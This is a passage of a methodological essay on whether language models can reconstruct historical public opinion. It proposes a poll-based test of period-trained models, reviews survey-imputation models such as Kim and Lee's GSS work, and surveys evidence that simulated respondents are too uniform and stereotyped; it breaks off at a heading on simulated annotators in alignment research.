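Göttlich and colleagues say that models with a strict cutoff reproduce the beliefs and moral judgments of a period more reliably, but they do not test this claim against polls. Their Ranke-4B models are well suited to such a test. The 1939 and 1946 versions overlap with national polling, and the earlier versions can serve as controls. If the team releases the models and their training text, as the summary on daily.dev says it will, researchers could run the following test.

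1. *Choose the questions.* Take about 100 yes-or-no questions that a pollster asked in the same words in 1937–1939 and again in 1944–1946, with microdata for both. Include as many as possible on which opinion moved by 10 points or more, and spread them over many subjects. Weight the answers with the set by Caughey and colleagues, which starts in 1936.
2. *Search the training text.* Look for each question and its result, since newspapers printed Gallup's findings. Score any question whose result turns up separately, because the model could be recalling it.
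3. *Collect the answers.* Describe people by sex, age, region, schooling and occupation, give the month and year, and read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from the base model. Combine the answers in the proportions of the weighted poll.
4. *Check the model's ability.* Have the 1939 version estimate Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote in each state, which its training text should contain. If it can't tell Vermont, which Roosevelt lost, from South Carolina, which he won overwhelmingly, it is too weak for its answers on attitudes to mean anything.

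The polls' original wording should cause less trouble than it did with Talkie, because these models are trained on text from the years when the polls were taken. The prompts still need to be tried first on questions left out of the main comparison. In the Time Machine study, Talkie completed "For a woman to end a pregnancy is" as if it were about childbirth. The trial should include both fixed answer options and open-ended sentences, because Kozlowski and colleagues found that GPT-3 did markedly worse with fixed options.

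**Scoring change.** Let p₃₉ and p₄₆ be the share of "yes" answers in the earlier and later polls, and m₃₉ and m₄₆ the shares from the two versions of the model. The score is

b = Σ (m₄₆ − m₃₉)(p₄₆ − p₃₉) / Σ (p₄₆ − p₃₉)², summed over the questions.

The value of b is 1 if the models reproduce every change in full and about 0 if their changes are unrelated to the real ones. Unlike the shift ratio, b accounts for the direction of each change and includes questions on which the model's answer stayed the same.

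It also guards against a misleading success. The 1946 version might match the 1946 polls better just because it had more training text, but then it should match the 1939 polls better too. Suppose opinion on some question rose from 30% to 50%, and the earlier and later versions give 45% and 52%. The later version is closer to the 1946 poll (2 points off, against 5) and further from the 1939 poll (22 points off, against 15), as expected if it has learned something about the later years. For this question alone, b is 7/20, or 0.35. An error that both versions share, such as being 10 points too high on everything, does not affect b.

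A hundred questions would give a reasonably precise estimate of b. If the real changes are typically 10 points and the models' answers also move by about 8 points for unrelated reasons, the standard error of b is 8 / (10 × √100), or 0.08.

**Scoring levels.** The second score is the mean absolute error of the 1939 version on the 1937–1939 polls, because a model could get changes right and still be far off on the percentages. The baseline is the 1913 version's error on the same prompts. If the difference between their errors has a standard deviation of about 12 points across questions, its average over 100 questions has a standard error of 1.2 points, so an advantage of 3 points would be clear.

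| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| b is clearly above 0, and the 1939 version beats the 1913 version by 3 points or more | Text from a period adds information about what its public told pollsters |
| b is near 0, but the 1939 version beats the 1913 version | The models reflect an era broadly but can't date a change within it |
| b is clearly above 0, but the 1913 version is as accurate on the 1937–1939 polls | The models may show which way opinion moved, but their percentages aren't specific to the period |
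| b is near 0, and the 1913 version is as accurate | The method has failed |

"Near 0" needs a definition before the test. A sensible definition is that the 95% interval for b includes 0 and lies entirely below 0.5. Present-day models that are told the year already reproduce between roughly a quarter and two-thirds of large changes, so a specially trained model that reproduces less than half adds little. If the interval includes both 0 and 0.5, the test is inconclusive and needs more questions.

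The result in the last row might come from the way the models mix old and new text. Text from 1940 to 1946 may make up only a few percent of the later version's training text, and the date in the prompt may not be enough to make the model draw on it. Researchers could check this by training the 1939 version further on text from 1940 to 1946 alone and calculating b again. If b rose, the text contained the opinions and the original training had diluted them. If b stayed near zero in a model that had passed the test on the 1936 vote, then more likely the newspapers and books of those years contain too little of what the public told Gallup.

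## How models trained on old survey answers do

Researchers can train a model on the answers people gave to interviewers and have it predict the missing answers, whereas present-day and period-trained models have to infer opinion from prose. Training on survey answers avoids much of the bias of old print, because interviewers questioned mill workers as well as journalists. The method works well when a survey included the same question in other years, but much less well for questions that were never asked. Its successes so far are weak evidence that it would work for years before the survey began.

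### Turning questions, people and years into vectors

In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) trained a model on General Social Survey (GSS) data from 1972 to 2021, which covers 68,846 people, 3,699 questions and 33 waves of interviews. They reduced every question to two answers. For example, "strongly agree" and "agree" count as "yes", while "disagree" and any middle option count as "no". The model represents an answer's question, respondent and year with one vector of 50 numbers each.

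1. *Question.* The language model Alpaca-7B reads the wording and turns it into 4,096 numbers, which a small added layer compresses to 50. Training adjusts the added layer but leaves Alpaca unchanged.
2. *Respondent.* Each person starts with 50 random numbers. Training adjusts them to fit the person's known answers, so people who answer alike tend to end up with similar vectors.
3. *Year.* Each wave also starts with random numbers, which training adjusts in the same way.

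The model joins the vectors into one list of 150 numbers, x₀, and passes it through three "cross layers". Each layer calculates

xₗ₊₁ = x₀ ⊙ (Wₗxₗ + bₗ) + xₗ,

where ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number and training sets the values of W and b. The multiplication lets the effect of one feature depend on the others. Being conservative, for instance, can matter more on a question about vaccine mandates, and more still during a pandemic. Three ordinary layers then produce a probability of "yes". For a topline, Kim and Lee average the probabilities of everyone interviewed that year, using the survey's weights, and apply a small statistical correction.

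Alpaca is given only the question, not the year or a description of the person. It therefore has little chance to repeat a poll result for a particular year, so recall is less of a concern than with a prompted model.

### Missing answers, missing years and missing questions

Kim and Lee tested the model on three tasks. For each task, they hid about a tenth of the data, trained the model on the rest, and had it predict the hidden part. They repeated this until the model had predicted all the data once.

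| Task | Hidden from the model | Still available |
|---|---|---|
| Imputation (a missing answer) | Individual answers, at random | The person's other answers, and other people's answers to the question that year |
| Retrodiction (a missing year) | Everyone's answers to a question in one year | The same question in other years, and other questions in that year |
| Unasked opinion (a missing question) | A question in every year | Answers to other questions |

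Their main measure for individuals is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one person who said "yes" and one who said "no", that the model ranks correctly. For example, the model ranks a pair correctly if it gives a 70% chance of "yes" to the person who said "yes" and 40% to the person who said "no". Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect ranking scores 1.

| | Imputation | Retrodiction | Unasked opinion |
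|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.868 | 0.862 | 0.701 |
| Toplines within 3 points | 74.0% | 50.6% | 10.8% |
| Toplines within 5 points | 91.9% | 73.6% | 17.5% |
| Toplines within 10 points | 99.3% | 94.6% | 34.3% |

(A comparison elsewhere in the paper gives a retrodiction AUC of 0.829.)

The average retrodicted topline was 3.8 points off, which is good enough for many purposes. But for questions hidden in every year, about two-thirds of the toplines were more than 10 points off. Kim and Lee advise against using such predictions for high-stakes decisions. They add that this test covers only questions related to others in the GSS, so it can't show how the model would do on an entirely new topic, such as attitudes to K-pop.

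The AUC overstates how well the model does historical work. It compares answers across different questions, so a model can raise its score a lot by predicting which statements nearly everyone accepts. When Kim and Lee shuffled the respondent vectors, so that each prediction used the wrong person's vector, the AUC was still 0.720. The correlation between predicted and real toplines, above 0.98 for retrodiction, has the same weakness. A model that predicted no change in opinion could also score highly, because toplines differ far more between questions than most of them change over time. The average error in percentage points is more informative.

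Real gaps are also harder to fill than the test suggests, because the GSS usually adds and drops questions in whole modules. Hiding one question about abortion leaves several similar ones in the data. When Kim and Lee hid whole modules, the average error rose to 5.3 points.

Replacing Alpaca with the much smaller RoBERTa-large lowered the AUC for retrodiction only from 0.862 to 0.854, so retrodiction depended mostly on the survey answers, not the choice of language model. For unasked questions, the same change lowered the AUC from 0.701 to 0.573. Newer models are therefore most likely to help with unasked questions.

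### Ordinary imputation and trend lines

Survey researchers already have ways to fill in missing answers. Multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE) uses regression to predict each one from the person's other answers. Like Kim and Lee's model, matrix factorisation gives each person and question a vector, but it doesn't use the question's wording.

| AUC | Kim and Lee's model | Matrix factorisation | MICE |
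|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.780 |
| Retrodiction | 0.862 | 0.807 | 0.727 |

The language model predicts scattered missing answers barely better than matrix factorisation does, and Kim and Lee agree that conventional methods are adequate for that task. The model's advantage is clearer when a whole year is missing.

*Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) compared six language models with MICE and other statistical methods on more than 5 million answers from four American and German surveys. It found that only the language models' performance varied with the survey's topic. It also stressed that imputation should give valid confidence intervals as well as good guesses. A historian who adds a retrodicted percentage to a trend as if it were a poll result will make the trend look more certain than it is.

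The simplest alternative for estimating toplines is to fit a straight or curved line to the question's results from other years. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Hidden year | Kim and Lee's model | Best trend line |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Less than 3 years from a known year | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 3 or more years from a known year | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Questions with volatile opinion | 4.5 | 4.2 |
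| Only two known years | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Only one known year | 5.1 | not available |

Trend lines are more accurate overall, but the model is more accurate when the known years are few or far from the year being predicted. Kim and Lee also claim that the model does better on volatile questions, but their evidence is a tiny difference in correlation, and the trend line's average error was smaller.

With only one known year, a researcher can't draw a trend and would reuse that year's figure. Kim and Lee report no result for this baseline, although the GSS asked 60% of its questions only once. This is the most important comparison still missing from their paper, and it would be cheap to add because a training run costs about $7.

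### The groups predicted worst

The model is less accurate for people with less money or schooling, for racial minorities and for political independents. In retrodiction, the AUC was 0.836 for white respondents, 0.819 for Black respondents and 0.814 for people of other races. It was 0.823 for people who hadn't finished high school and 0.850 for people with graduate degrees.

Matrix factorisation uses no text but has similar gaps between groups, so Kim and Lee think the gaps mostly reflect how strongly each group's opinions on different issues are correlated, rather than biased training text. Someone whose views on taxes, abortion and guns all follow a party line is easy to predict from a few answers. The gaps are small, but a group's AUC doesn't show whether the model correctly estimates the percentage of the group giving each answer.

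### Other pollsters and same-sex marriage

Kim and Lee couldn't use the GSS to check estimates for years when it didn't include the question, so they searched the Roper archive for similar questions from other pollsters. They matched questions by wording, then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether a "yes" to one would generally imply a "yes" to the other.

| Compared with other pollsters' results | Question-year pairs | Correlation | Average difference |
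|---|---|---|---|
| Real GSS result, same year | 579 | 0.82 | 11.2 points |
| Model, years when the GSS asked | 579 | 0.81 | 11.3 points |
| Model, years when the GSS didn't ask | 624 | 0.79 | 12.0 points |

The model did nearly as well as the GSS itself, whose performance Kim and Lee treat as the practical ceiling. This is encouraging, but the ceiling is low because two good national surveys shouldn't differ by 11 points in the same year. Many of the matched questions probably differed in wording or meaning. If the two sources of error are independent, a typical model error of 4.3 points would raise the difference from 11.2 to √(11.2² + 4.3²) = 12.0 points. That is consistent with the model's errors within the GSS, but the check is too coarse to confirm an estimate for any one question.

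Same-sex marriage is the paper's best-known example. The GSS asked whether "homosexual couples have the right to marry one another" in seven waves from 2006 to 2018, and the model estimated the answers back to 1972. From 1992 on, its estimates follow the gradual rise in support that other pollsters found. Kim and Lee have no matching poll for the twenty years before that.

They also removed the 50 questions most closely correlated with this one, such as whether gay sex is wrong, and the AUC hardly fell. But their list leaves out an almost identical question about whether gay couples *should* have the right to marry. The GSS never asked both questions in the same wave, so nobody answered both and their correlation can't be calculated. The model could still learn from the near-duplicate, which makes the example less impressive.

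The word "should" also had a large effect on the estimates. Averaged over all respondents, the model predicted 37.4% agreement without it and 27.9% with it. No GSS wave can show whether real people's answers would have differed by that much, which a historian would need to know to date the start of a rise in support.

In one longer-range check, the model estimated 2019 opinion on busing Black and white children between school districts, which the GSS had stopped asking about in 1996. The estimate was close to the result of a Gallup poll from 2019.

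### Learning to answer new questions

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*, tried to improve predictions for unasked questions by fine-tuning language models on group percentages. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 training questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with separate results for 22 groups such as Southerners, Democrats and people on low incomes. The prompt names a group and a question, and training moves the model's probabilities towards the group's real answers by reducing

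Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ), summed over the options,

where pₖ is the group's share for option k and qₖ is the model's. The penalty is heavy when the model gives a low probability to a common answer.

Suh and colleagues tested the models on about 500 questions from Pew waves left out of training and on 133 questions from the 2022 GSS. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance for Llama-3-70B.

| | Unseen Pew waves | GSS 2022 |
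|---|---|---|
| Equal share for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt, no fine-tuning | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Across four models, fine-tuning cut the distance by 32 to 46% compared with the best alternative. On the GSS, it closed about half of Llama's remaining gap to the human floor. Fine-tuning also improved results for groups missing from the training data, such as people under 30.

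The unseen waves test the model on new topics, not new periods. The model learns from prompts that give a group and a question but no year, so it would give the same answer for 1990 as for 2020. Suh and colleagues leave changing opinion as an open question. An obvious next step is to add the year to each prompt and train on decades of polls. Suh and colleagues estimate that one of their smaller models would need 25 times as much data to get from 0.096 to 0.07 on the Pew questions. The Roper archive has far more questions than that would require, but they are spread over ninety years.

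Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave language models a person's answers to 28 questions and had the models predict that person's answers to 14 others. Despite the paper's title, both sets of questions came from the same 2024 Taiwanese election survey. The best language model, with no training on the survey, got 52.1% right. Always guessing the most common answer got 46.6%, and a random forest (an ordinary machine-learning method) trained on about 960 other respondents got 58.3%.

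The gap was widest on the question of whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, where the language models averaged 23% and the random forest got 56%. The language models did worse even though their prompts included the population's overall distribution of answers, which a historian with no poll wouldn't have. The result favours training on real answers from the population in question.

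*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) comes closer to real transfer between surveys. It trains the language model Qwen3-14B on individual answers pooled from several surveys, so that patterns in one can help predict answers in another. The equivalent historical test would be to train on Gallup's polls and predict Roper's from the same years.

### Between two surveys and before the first

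Success at estimating a year between two known years (interpolation) is weak evidence that a model can estimate years outside that range (extrapolation), as the question about a woman president shows.

The straight line between the 1955 and 1974 polls missed the 1969 figure by 15 points, but the true figure lay between the two known ones, as it must if opinion moves in one direction. Extrapolation doesn't have a known figure on each side to limit the error. A straight line through the results for 1969 (58% of people with an opinion) and 1974 (80%), extended back to 1955, gives −4%; the real figure was 54%. An S-shaped curve that can't go below zero gives 7%, which is possible but still 47 points too low.

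Kim and Lee's model did much better than this when it estimated answers for years before the GSS first asked a question. It missed by 4.6 points on average, compared with 3.4 points for years between those in which the question was asked. But the GSS had interviewed people about other things in the earlier years, so the model already had vectors for those people and years. To estimate support for same-sex marriage in 1985, for example, it can use what people interviewed that year said about religion, premarital sex and gay relationships.

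There are no GSS respondents from 1960, so a model's year vector for 1960 would remain a list of random numbers. Using the older respondents of 1972 to stand in for the adults of 1960 would assume that people keep their opinions. Support for a woman president rose by 22 points between 1969 and 1974, so many people must have changed their minds, because too few die or come of age in five years to explain the rise.

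Even within the GSS years, the test hides only answers from years when the survey asked the question. Kim and Lee note that surveys tend to add questions after an issue attracts public attention, so the years without the question are often years when few people had thought about it. Many Americans in 1972 may have had no opinion on same-sex marriage, but a model trained only on "yes" and "no" answers will still assign them one or the other.

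Gallup's microdata from 1936 on could extend the method further back, using questions shared with the GSS to link the two surveys. Kim and Lee suggest training on several surveys together, but warn that this may not work well if the surveys' questions, or the relationships between people's opinions, differ too much. A fair test would withhold all respondents from every GSS wave before 1985, train a model on Gallup's earlier polls and the later GSS waves, and use it to estimate the missing toplines.

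## Simulated respondents who are too alike and too stereotyped

A simulation can match a poll's average answer and still describe a public that never existed. A correct average can hide four faults:

- *Too little variation within a group.* Nearly all the simulated mill hands give the same answer, while real mill hands disagreed.
- *Too much difference between groups.* Simulated mill hands and farmers are further apart than the real ones were.
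- *Answers that follow one trait too neatly.* Every simulated Democrat gives the typical Democratic answer, whatever else the prompt says about the person.
- *An outsider's view.* The simulated mill hand sounds like a reformer's idea of a mill hand.

### Ten invented people

Suppose five farmers and five mill hands rate labour unions from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), and two simulations are meant to reproduce their answers.

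| | Farmers | Mill hands | Average of all ten | Variance within groups | Variance between groups | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 1.84 | 0.16 | 2.00 |
| Uniform simulation | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.0 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Stereotyped simulation | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 3.0 | 0.24 | 1.96 | 2.20 |

Both simulations get the average exactly right. The variance ratio exposes the uniform one, which has a tenth of the real variance. It doesn't expose the stereotyped one, whose ratio is 1.1, because

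total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group averages,

and the exaggerated gap between farmers and mill hands makes up for the missing disagreement among them. A researcher therefore has to calculate the two parts separately, which requires microdata.

### What the early studies found

The best-known studies date from 2023 and used models that are now obsolete. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models 1,498 questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer. They scored agreement as 1 minus the Wasserstein distance, so a perfect match gets 1. When the prompt didn't describe a respondent, every model was further from the American public than any of 60 demographic groups was. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans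 agree with each other on climate change.

The scores for two OpenAI models show what changed when developers began training on human feedback, which means training a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly.

| Match with the opinions of | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (trained on feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| People earning under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| People earning $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
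| Very conservative people | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The feedback-trained model's answers were closer to those of liberals and the well-off than to those of conservatives and the poor. But it matched even liberals less well than the base model did, which a shift to the left can't explain. The main reason is that its answers varied too little. It typically gave one answer a probability above 99%, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, higher than real Democrats did.

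Santurkar and colleagues then prompted the models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups. They tried three styles of prompt and kept the best one for each question. Most models' answers came modestly closer to the group's, but most of the groups that had been matched badly before were still matched worse than the others.

In April 2023, political scientists had ChatGPT answer as 7,530 real participants in the ANES voter surveys and rate parties and social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings were fairly close to the real ones. Within each party, however, feelings about liberals, conservatives and the parties were often 10 to 20 points too extreme, and the simulated respondents varied too little. The gap between a person's ratings of their own party and the other one had a standard deviation of 16 points among simulated partisans, compared with 31 among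 real ones. A researcher using the simulated figures to plan a survey would have concluded that 33 partisans were enough to detect the growth in this gap since 2012, while the real figures imply about 300.

The researchers also ran a simpler version of the prompt in April, June and July. The answers changed little between April and June. In July, after OpenAI had updated the model, the coldest ratings were warmer and the warmest were slightly cooler.

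Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested whether models portray a group as its members do or as outsiders imagine it. They compared four models' written answers with those of 3,200 people, covering 16 identities. Some people answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. When asked what it is like to belong to the group, the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' than to the members' in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 of 24 for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. Each group's 24 comparisons come from one question, scored in six ways for four models, so they are far from independent.

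The effect also appeared on political questions. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", which is the sort of thing a sighted person might expect a blind person to bring up. Wang and colleagues found no such effect on tasks of judging or labeling text, where the description of the person made little difference to the answers.

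### Newer models

Simulated respondents have remained too alike through several generations of models. In Huang and Lee's test, GPT-5.4-mini's answers about vaccines had only about a quarter of the variance of real answers. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a preregistered study, compared simulated answers with those of people surveyed in 2026. The simulation ranked 22 questions by their average answer fairly well (a correlation of 0.71), but its respondents agreed with each other more than people did. It also predicted which questions would divide the public by three of four traits, but not by the fourth, ideology. In a pilot on the 2024 survey, the simulation got the direction of the ideological difference right on only 12 of 32 questions, fewer than the 16 expected by chance.

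The Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. In the invented example, the stereotyped simulation has the first fault and the uniform simulation has the second, but real models evidently have both.

In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) compared three leading models with ten American and Canadian surveys on seven topics, from crime to technology. Depending on the topic, the models made the differences between groups too large or too small, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. They erased differences in people's reports of their own experience, such as access to services, and exaggerated other differences by education, sex and race. Giving every group the survey's average answer would have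 been more accurate than using the models' answers, as Doudkin had found for three unusual groups. The models were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

Ratto's result and *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025) both rule out a simple correction, such as halving every gap between groups on the assumption that the model doubles it. *Machine Bias* found that models' answers on each topic had a strong bias and a low variance, and that the bias varied randomly from one topic to the next. Weighting could offset some of the error if models always took the side of educated liberals, but it can't correct a bias with no fixed direction. An average over many topics can also hide such a bias. Santurkar and colleagues had noticed something similar in 2023, when even the models that were liberal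 overall matched conservatives best on religion.

### One person's answers taken together

Real people's opinions are loosely connected. In *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested whether a model reproduces the strength of these connections. They used Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer option, and 20 two-option questions from Pew surveys between 2017 and 2021. One question was whether men and women are basically similar in their abilities at work.

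| Share who said "similar" | Survey | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63% | 61% |
| Men who said traditional values describe them well | 56% | 16% |
| Men who said they don't | 78% | 81% |
| Women who said traditional values describe them well | 62% | 20% |

The model's overall share of respondents who thought the sexes similar at work is only two points off the survey's. But among men, holding traditional values lowered that share by 22 points in the survey and by 65 points in the model. Most real traditionalists thought the sexes similar at work, but a researcher who relied on Jev would have concluded that most did not.

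Other connections between answers were too weak. In the survey, people's expectations for race relations in 2050 were strongly related to their expectations for public education, with an odds ratio of 7.5 (1 means no relationship). Jev's odds ratio was 2.6. For views on labour unions and the fairness of the economic system, Jev's odds ratio was 2.7, almost the same as the survey's 2.8. Wu and Xiao chose the questions by hand and tested one version of one model, so these results show that large errors occur but not how often.

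A simulation can match the overall percentage giving each answer and still make such errors. In the 2019 survey, 28% of people had both credit-card debt and a car loan, but the separate percentages for each kind of debt were compatible with anywhere from 0 to 41% having both. When Jev filled in simulated people's answers one at a time, 16% had both.

Reversing the last two questions also mattered, moving 12% of the simulated population to a different combination of answers in one case and 9% in another. At least one of the two orders must therefore be wrong by half the difference or more. This check needs no survey data, so historians can use it for years that have no polls. A model may still pass if it makes the same error in both orders.

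GPT-4o did better on a broader test of which opinions go together. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) had 376 Americans rate 64 statements, which gives 2,016 pairs. For each pair, they gave GPT-4o a person's rating of one statement and had it predict the rating of the other. The model's correlations matched the human ones well in rank and direction (r = 0.80), and nearly as well (0.77) for pairs of statements with little similarity in meaning, such as those on gun control and abortion.

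The human correlations ran from −0.65 to 0.76, while most of GPT-4o's were close to −1 or 1. The method would produce much of this gap even if GPT-4o did not exaggerate how strongly opinions are linked. Ma and Powell calculated each correlation from five predictions, one for each possible answer to the first statement, with the temperature near zero. If the predictions rise steadily with the first answer, the correlation is close to 1 even when real people's answers vary widely around them. The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o can predict which opinions go together, but weak evidence about how strongly it links them.

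Models rely on party more than on any other trait. Political scientists who tested models on a range of issues in 2026 found that the predictions relied heavily on party for every issue and were much worse for people with uncommon combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans.

### Why it happens

Wang and colleagues attribute uniformity to the way models are trained on text, which rewards the more likely continuation. This explanation seems incomplete. Suppose 60% of the people who fit a description say "yes" in the training text. The usual training penalty is the average of −ln(probability given to the actual answer). A model that gives "yes" a probability of 60% has a penalty of 0.67, and one that gives it 99% has a penalty of 1.85. Learning to predict text therefore favours the real mix of answers.

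Feedback training is a more likely cause of this uniformity. If raters like one answer even slightly more than another, a model earns the highest average rating by always giving the preferred one. The collapse of text-davinci-003 onto single answers fits this explanation, although the two OpenAI models also differed in other ways.

*Thin descriptions* make simulated respondents too alike mainly when each answer is the model's best guess. Suppose the facts in a prompt explain 10% of the variance in people's answers. If each simulated respondent gives the average answer of people with those facts, the variance ratio is 0.1, even if those averages are exactly right. Drawing each answer at random from the correct distribution for those people would restore the full variance. Bang and colleagues cite three studies in which descriptions of this kind explained little of the variation between individuals,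 so the loss of variance could be large.

The most likely source of misportrayal is text about a group written by people outside it. Writers seldom state their own race or disability, so a phrase such as "a blind person" mostly appears in text about blind people, much of it written by people who aren't blind. Wang and colleagues suggest this is also why White people scored so badly, since White writers rarely mention being White, while other people do mention it when writing about them.

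*Socially desirable answers* are a further cause. People give interviewers respectable answers, and chat models do so even more. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) compared three models with the 2020 ANES on nine questions with a clearly respectable answer, on subjects such as refugees, gay marriage and health insurance. On a scale where 0 matches people's answers and 1 is the maximum lean towards the respectable answer, the models averaged 0.12 to 0.22. The respectable answer was also the more left-wing one on all nine questions, so some of this lean may be political.

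### Remedies and what they gained

*Rewording the question* is the easiest remedy. Chapala and colleagues changed "what do you think" to "what would this respondent think" and, on some questions, also replaced loaded words. They separately tried a preamble that asked for sincere answers and promised not to judge them. In the table, a negative change means the model's answers moved closer to those of real people.

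| Size of the desirability gap, ignoring direction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.314 | 0.178 | 0.198 |
| Change with reworded questions | −0.065 | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Change with the sincerity preamble | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065 |

Rewording the questions removed about a fifth to a quarter of the gap in two models and widened it in the third. With only nine questions, just one of the two improvements was clearly distinguishable from zero. Third-person phrasing alone reduced the gap more reliably in those two models. The preamble, which survey researchers use to put people at ease, clearly widened the gap with GPT-4.1-mini.

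Real answers from the same person help more than demographic facts. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), which simulated attitudes to retirement, respondents built from a person's other survey answers varied more on all four scales than those built from demographic facts alone. Only the respondents built from survey answers reproduced effects that depended on three traits at once. Bang and colleagues likewise found that the strongest models improved substantially when given real answers from the same survey.

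Life stories that a model makes up are less useful. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* reports a test in which such backstories still left errors in how answers correlated. It also reports that a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical formula for generating correlated answers, did as well as the best language models, which should worry anyone selling simulated respondents.

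Even a simulation built from a long record of one person's answers, which companies call a digital twin, can be inaccurate. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which the twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they were modelled on. Pew's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) found them especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. The simulations in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on questions that pollsters ask less often. More data and bigger models didn't help. Morris, Leff and Enns work for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, but Pew's findings are similar.

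*Base models* have not had feedback training, so their answers should be less uniform. But a wide spread of answers can also be noise. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024) tested 43 models on a US census survey and found that the order and labels of the options determined their answers, and that the models tended to pick whichever option was labelled "A". Once the researchers shuffled the options, the answers were close to random. In the invented example, a model that picked numbers from 1 to 5 at random would match both the average and the total variance of the ten real people. A variance ratio near 1 is therefore evidence for a model only if its simulated groups also differ from each other as the real groups do.

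Suh and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on survey answers brings its percentages closer to those of real groups. However, fine-tuning only partly restores the variety in the answers. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, a model trained on an earlier survey wave learned which questions people disagreed about most, but still underestimated how much they disagreed. According to the *Latent-Predisposition* paper's summary, neither fine-tuning nor prompting with descriptions has reproduced the correlations between answers in the World Values Survey.

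Wang and colleagues tried two changes, neither of which removed the problem. Using names that suggest an identity, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man" often produced answers closer to what Black men and women wrote themselves. Raising the temperature increased variety, but it also makes each simulated person less consistent.

A researcher who needs only percentages by group can avoid the uniformity of individual answers by asking the model to estimate the distribution directly. The model can still stereotype the groups by exaggerating the differences between them.

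### Why the past is harder

Many of Gallup's early questions allowed only "yes" or "no". The variance of such answers is P(1 − P), where P is the share who said "yes", so a simulation that gets P right also gets the total variance right. But it could match a 60% "yes" share by having everyone in some groups say "yes" and everyone in the others say "no". To detect this, a tester would have to check the results for each group and how each person's answers combine across questions.

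The groups in old polls are often too small for that. Black Americans made up 3% of Gallup's 1940 samples, or about 45 people in a poll of 1,500. If their opinion was evenly divided, a researcher would have to pool about nine polls that asked the same question at about the same time to get the standard error down to 2.5 points. It is much better to start with men and women, because even women, who were under-sampled, numbered about 500 per poll.

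Small groups also make stereotyping look accurate. If Black and white Americans had agreed completely on some question, a poll with 45 Black respondents would still have shown a gap of about 6 points on average, through sampling error alone. A model that invented a 6-point gap would then seem to have its size about right. Testers should check the direction of the gap across many questions, since chance gaps will match the direction of the simulated gap only half the time.

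Simulations of past opinion probably also reflect outsiders' views more than simulations of the present do, because outsiders wrote most of the surviving text about groups such as Black sharecroppers. Identity-coded names are unlikely to help much, because they work only if people with such names left text behind. Fiction may add more exaggeration, as it did with the film characters who answered the World Values Survey.

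Finally, the respectable answer changes over time. In 1937, 63% of Americans told Gallup they would not vote for a woman for president, and some who privately would have may have said "no" to the interviewer. A chat model leans towards the answer that is respectable now, which is "yes". Rewording the question to counter that lean would mean the simulation and the poll no longer asked the same thing. A safer option is to keep Gallup's wording and change only the instruction around it, asking the model to predict what the respondent told the interviewer.

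## Simulated annotators in alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend, and much of it depends on people labelling or rating what models write. Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often use language models as simulated annotators instead. Many ratings are opinions, so the faults found by comparing simulated respondents with real polls could also distort the labels that developers use to train new models.

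### Where models replace raters

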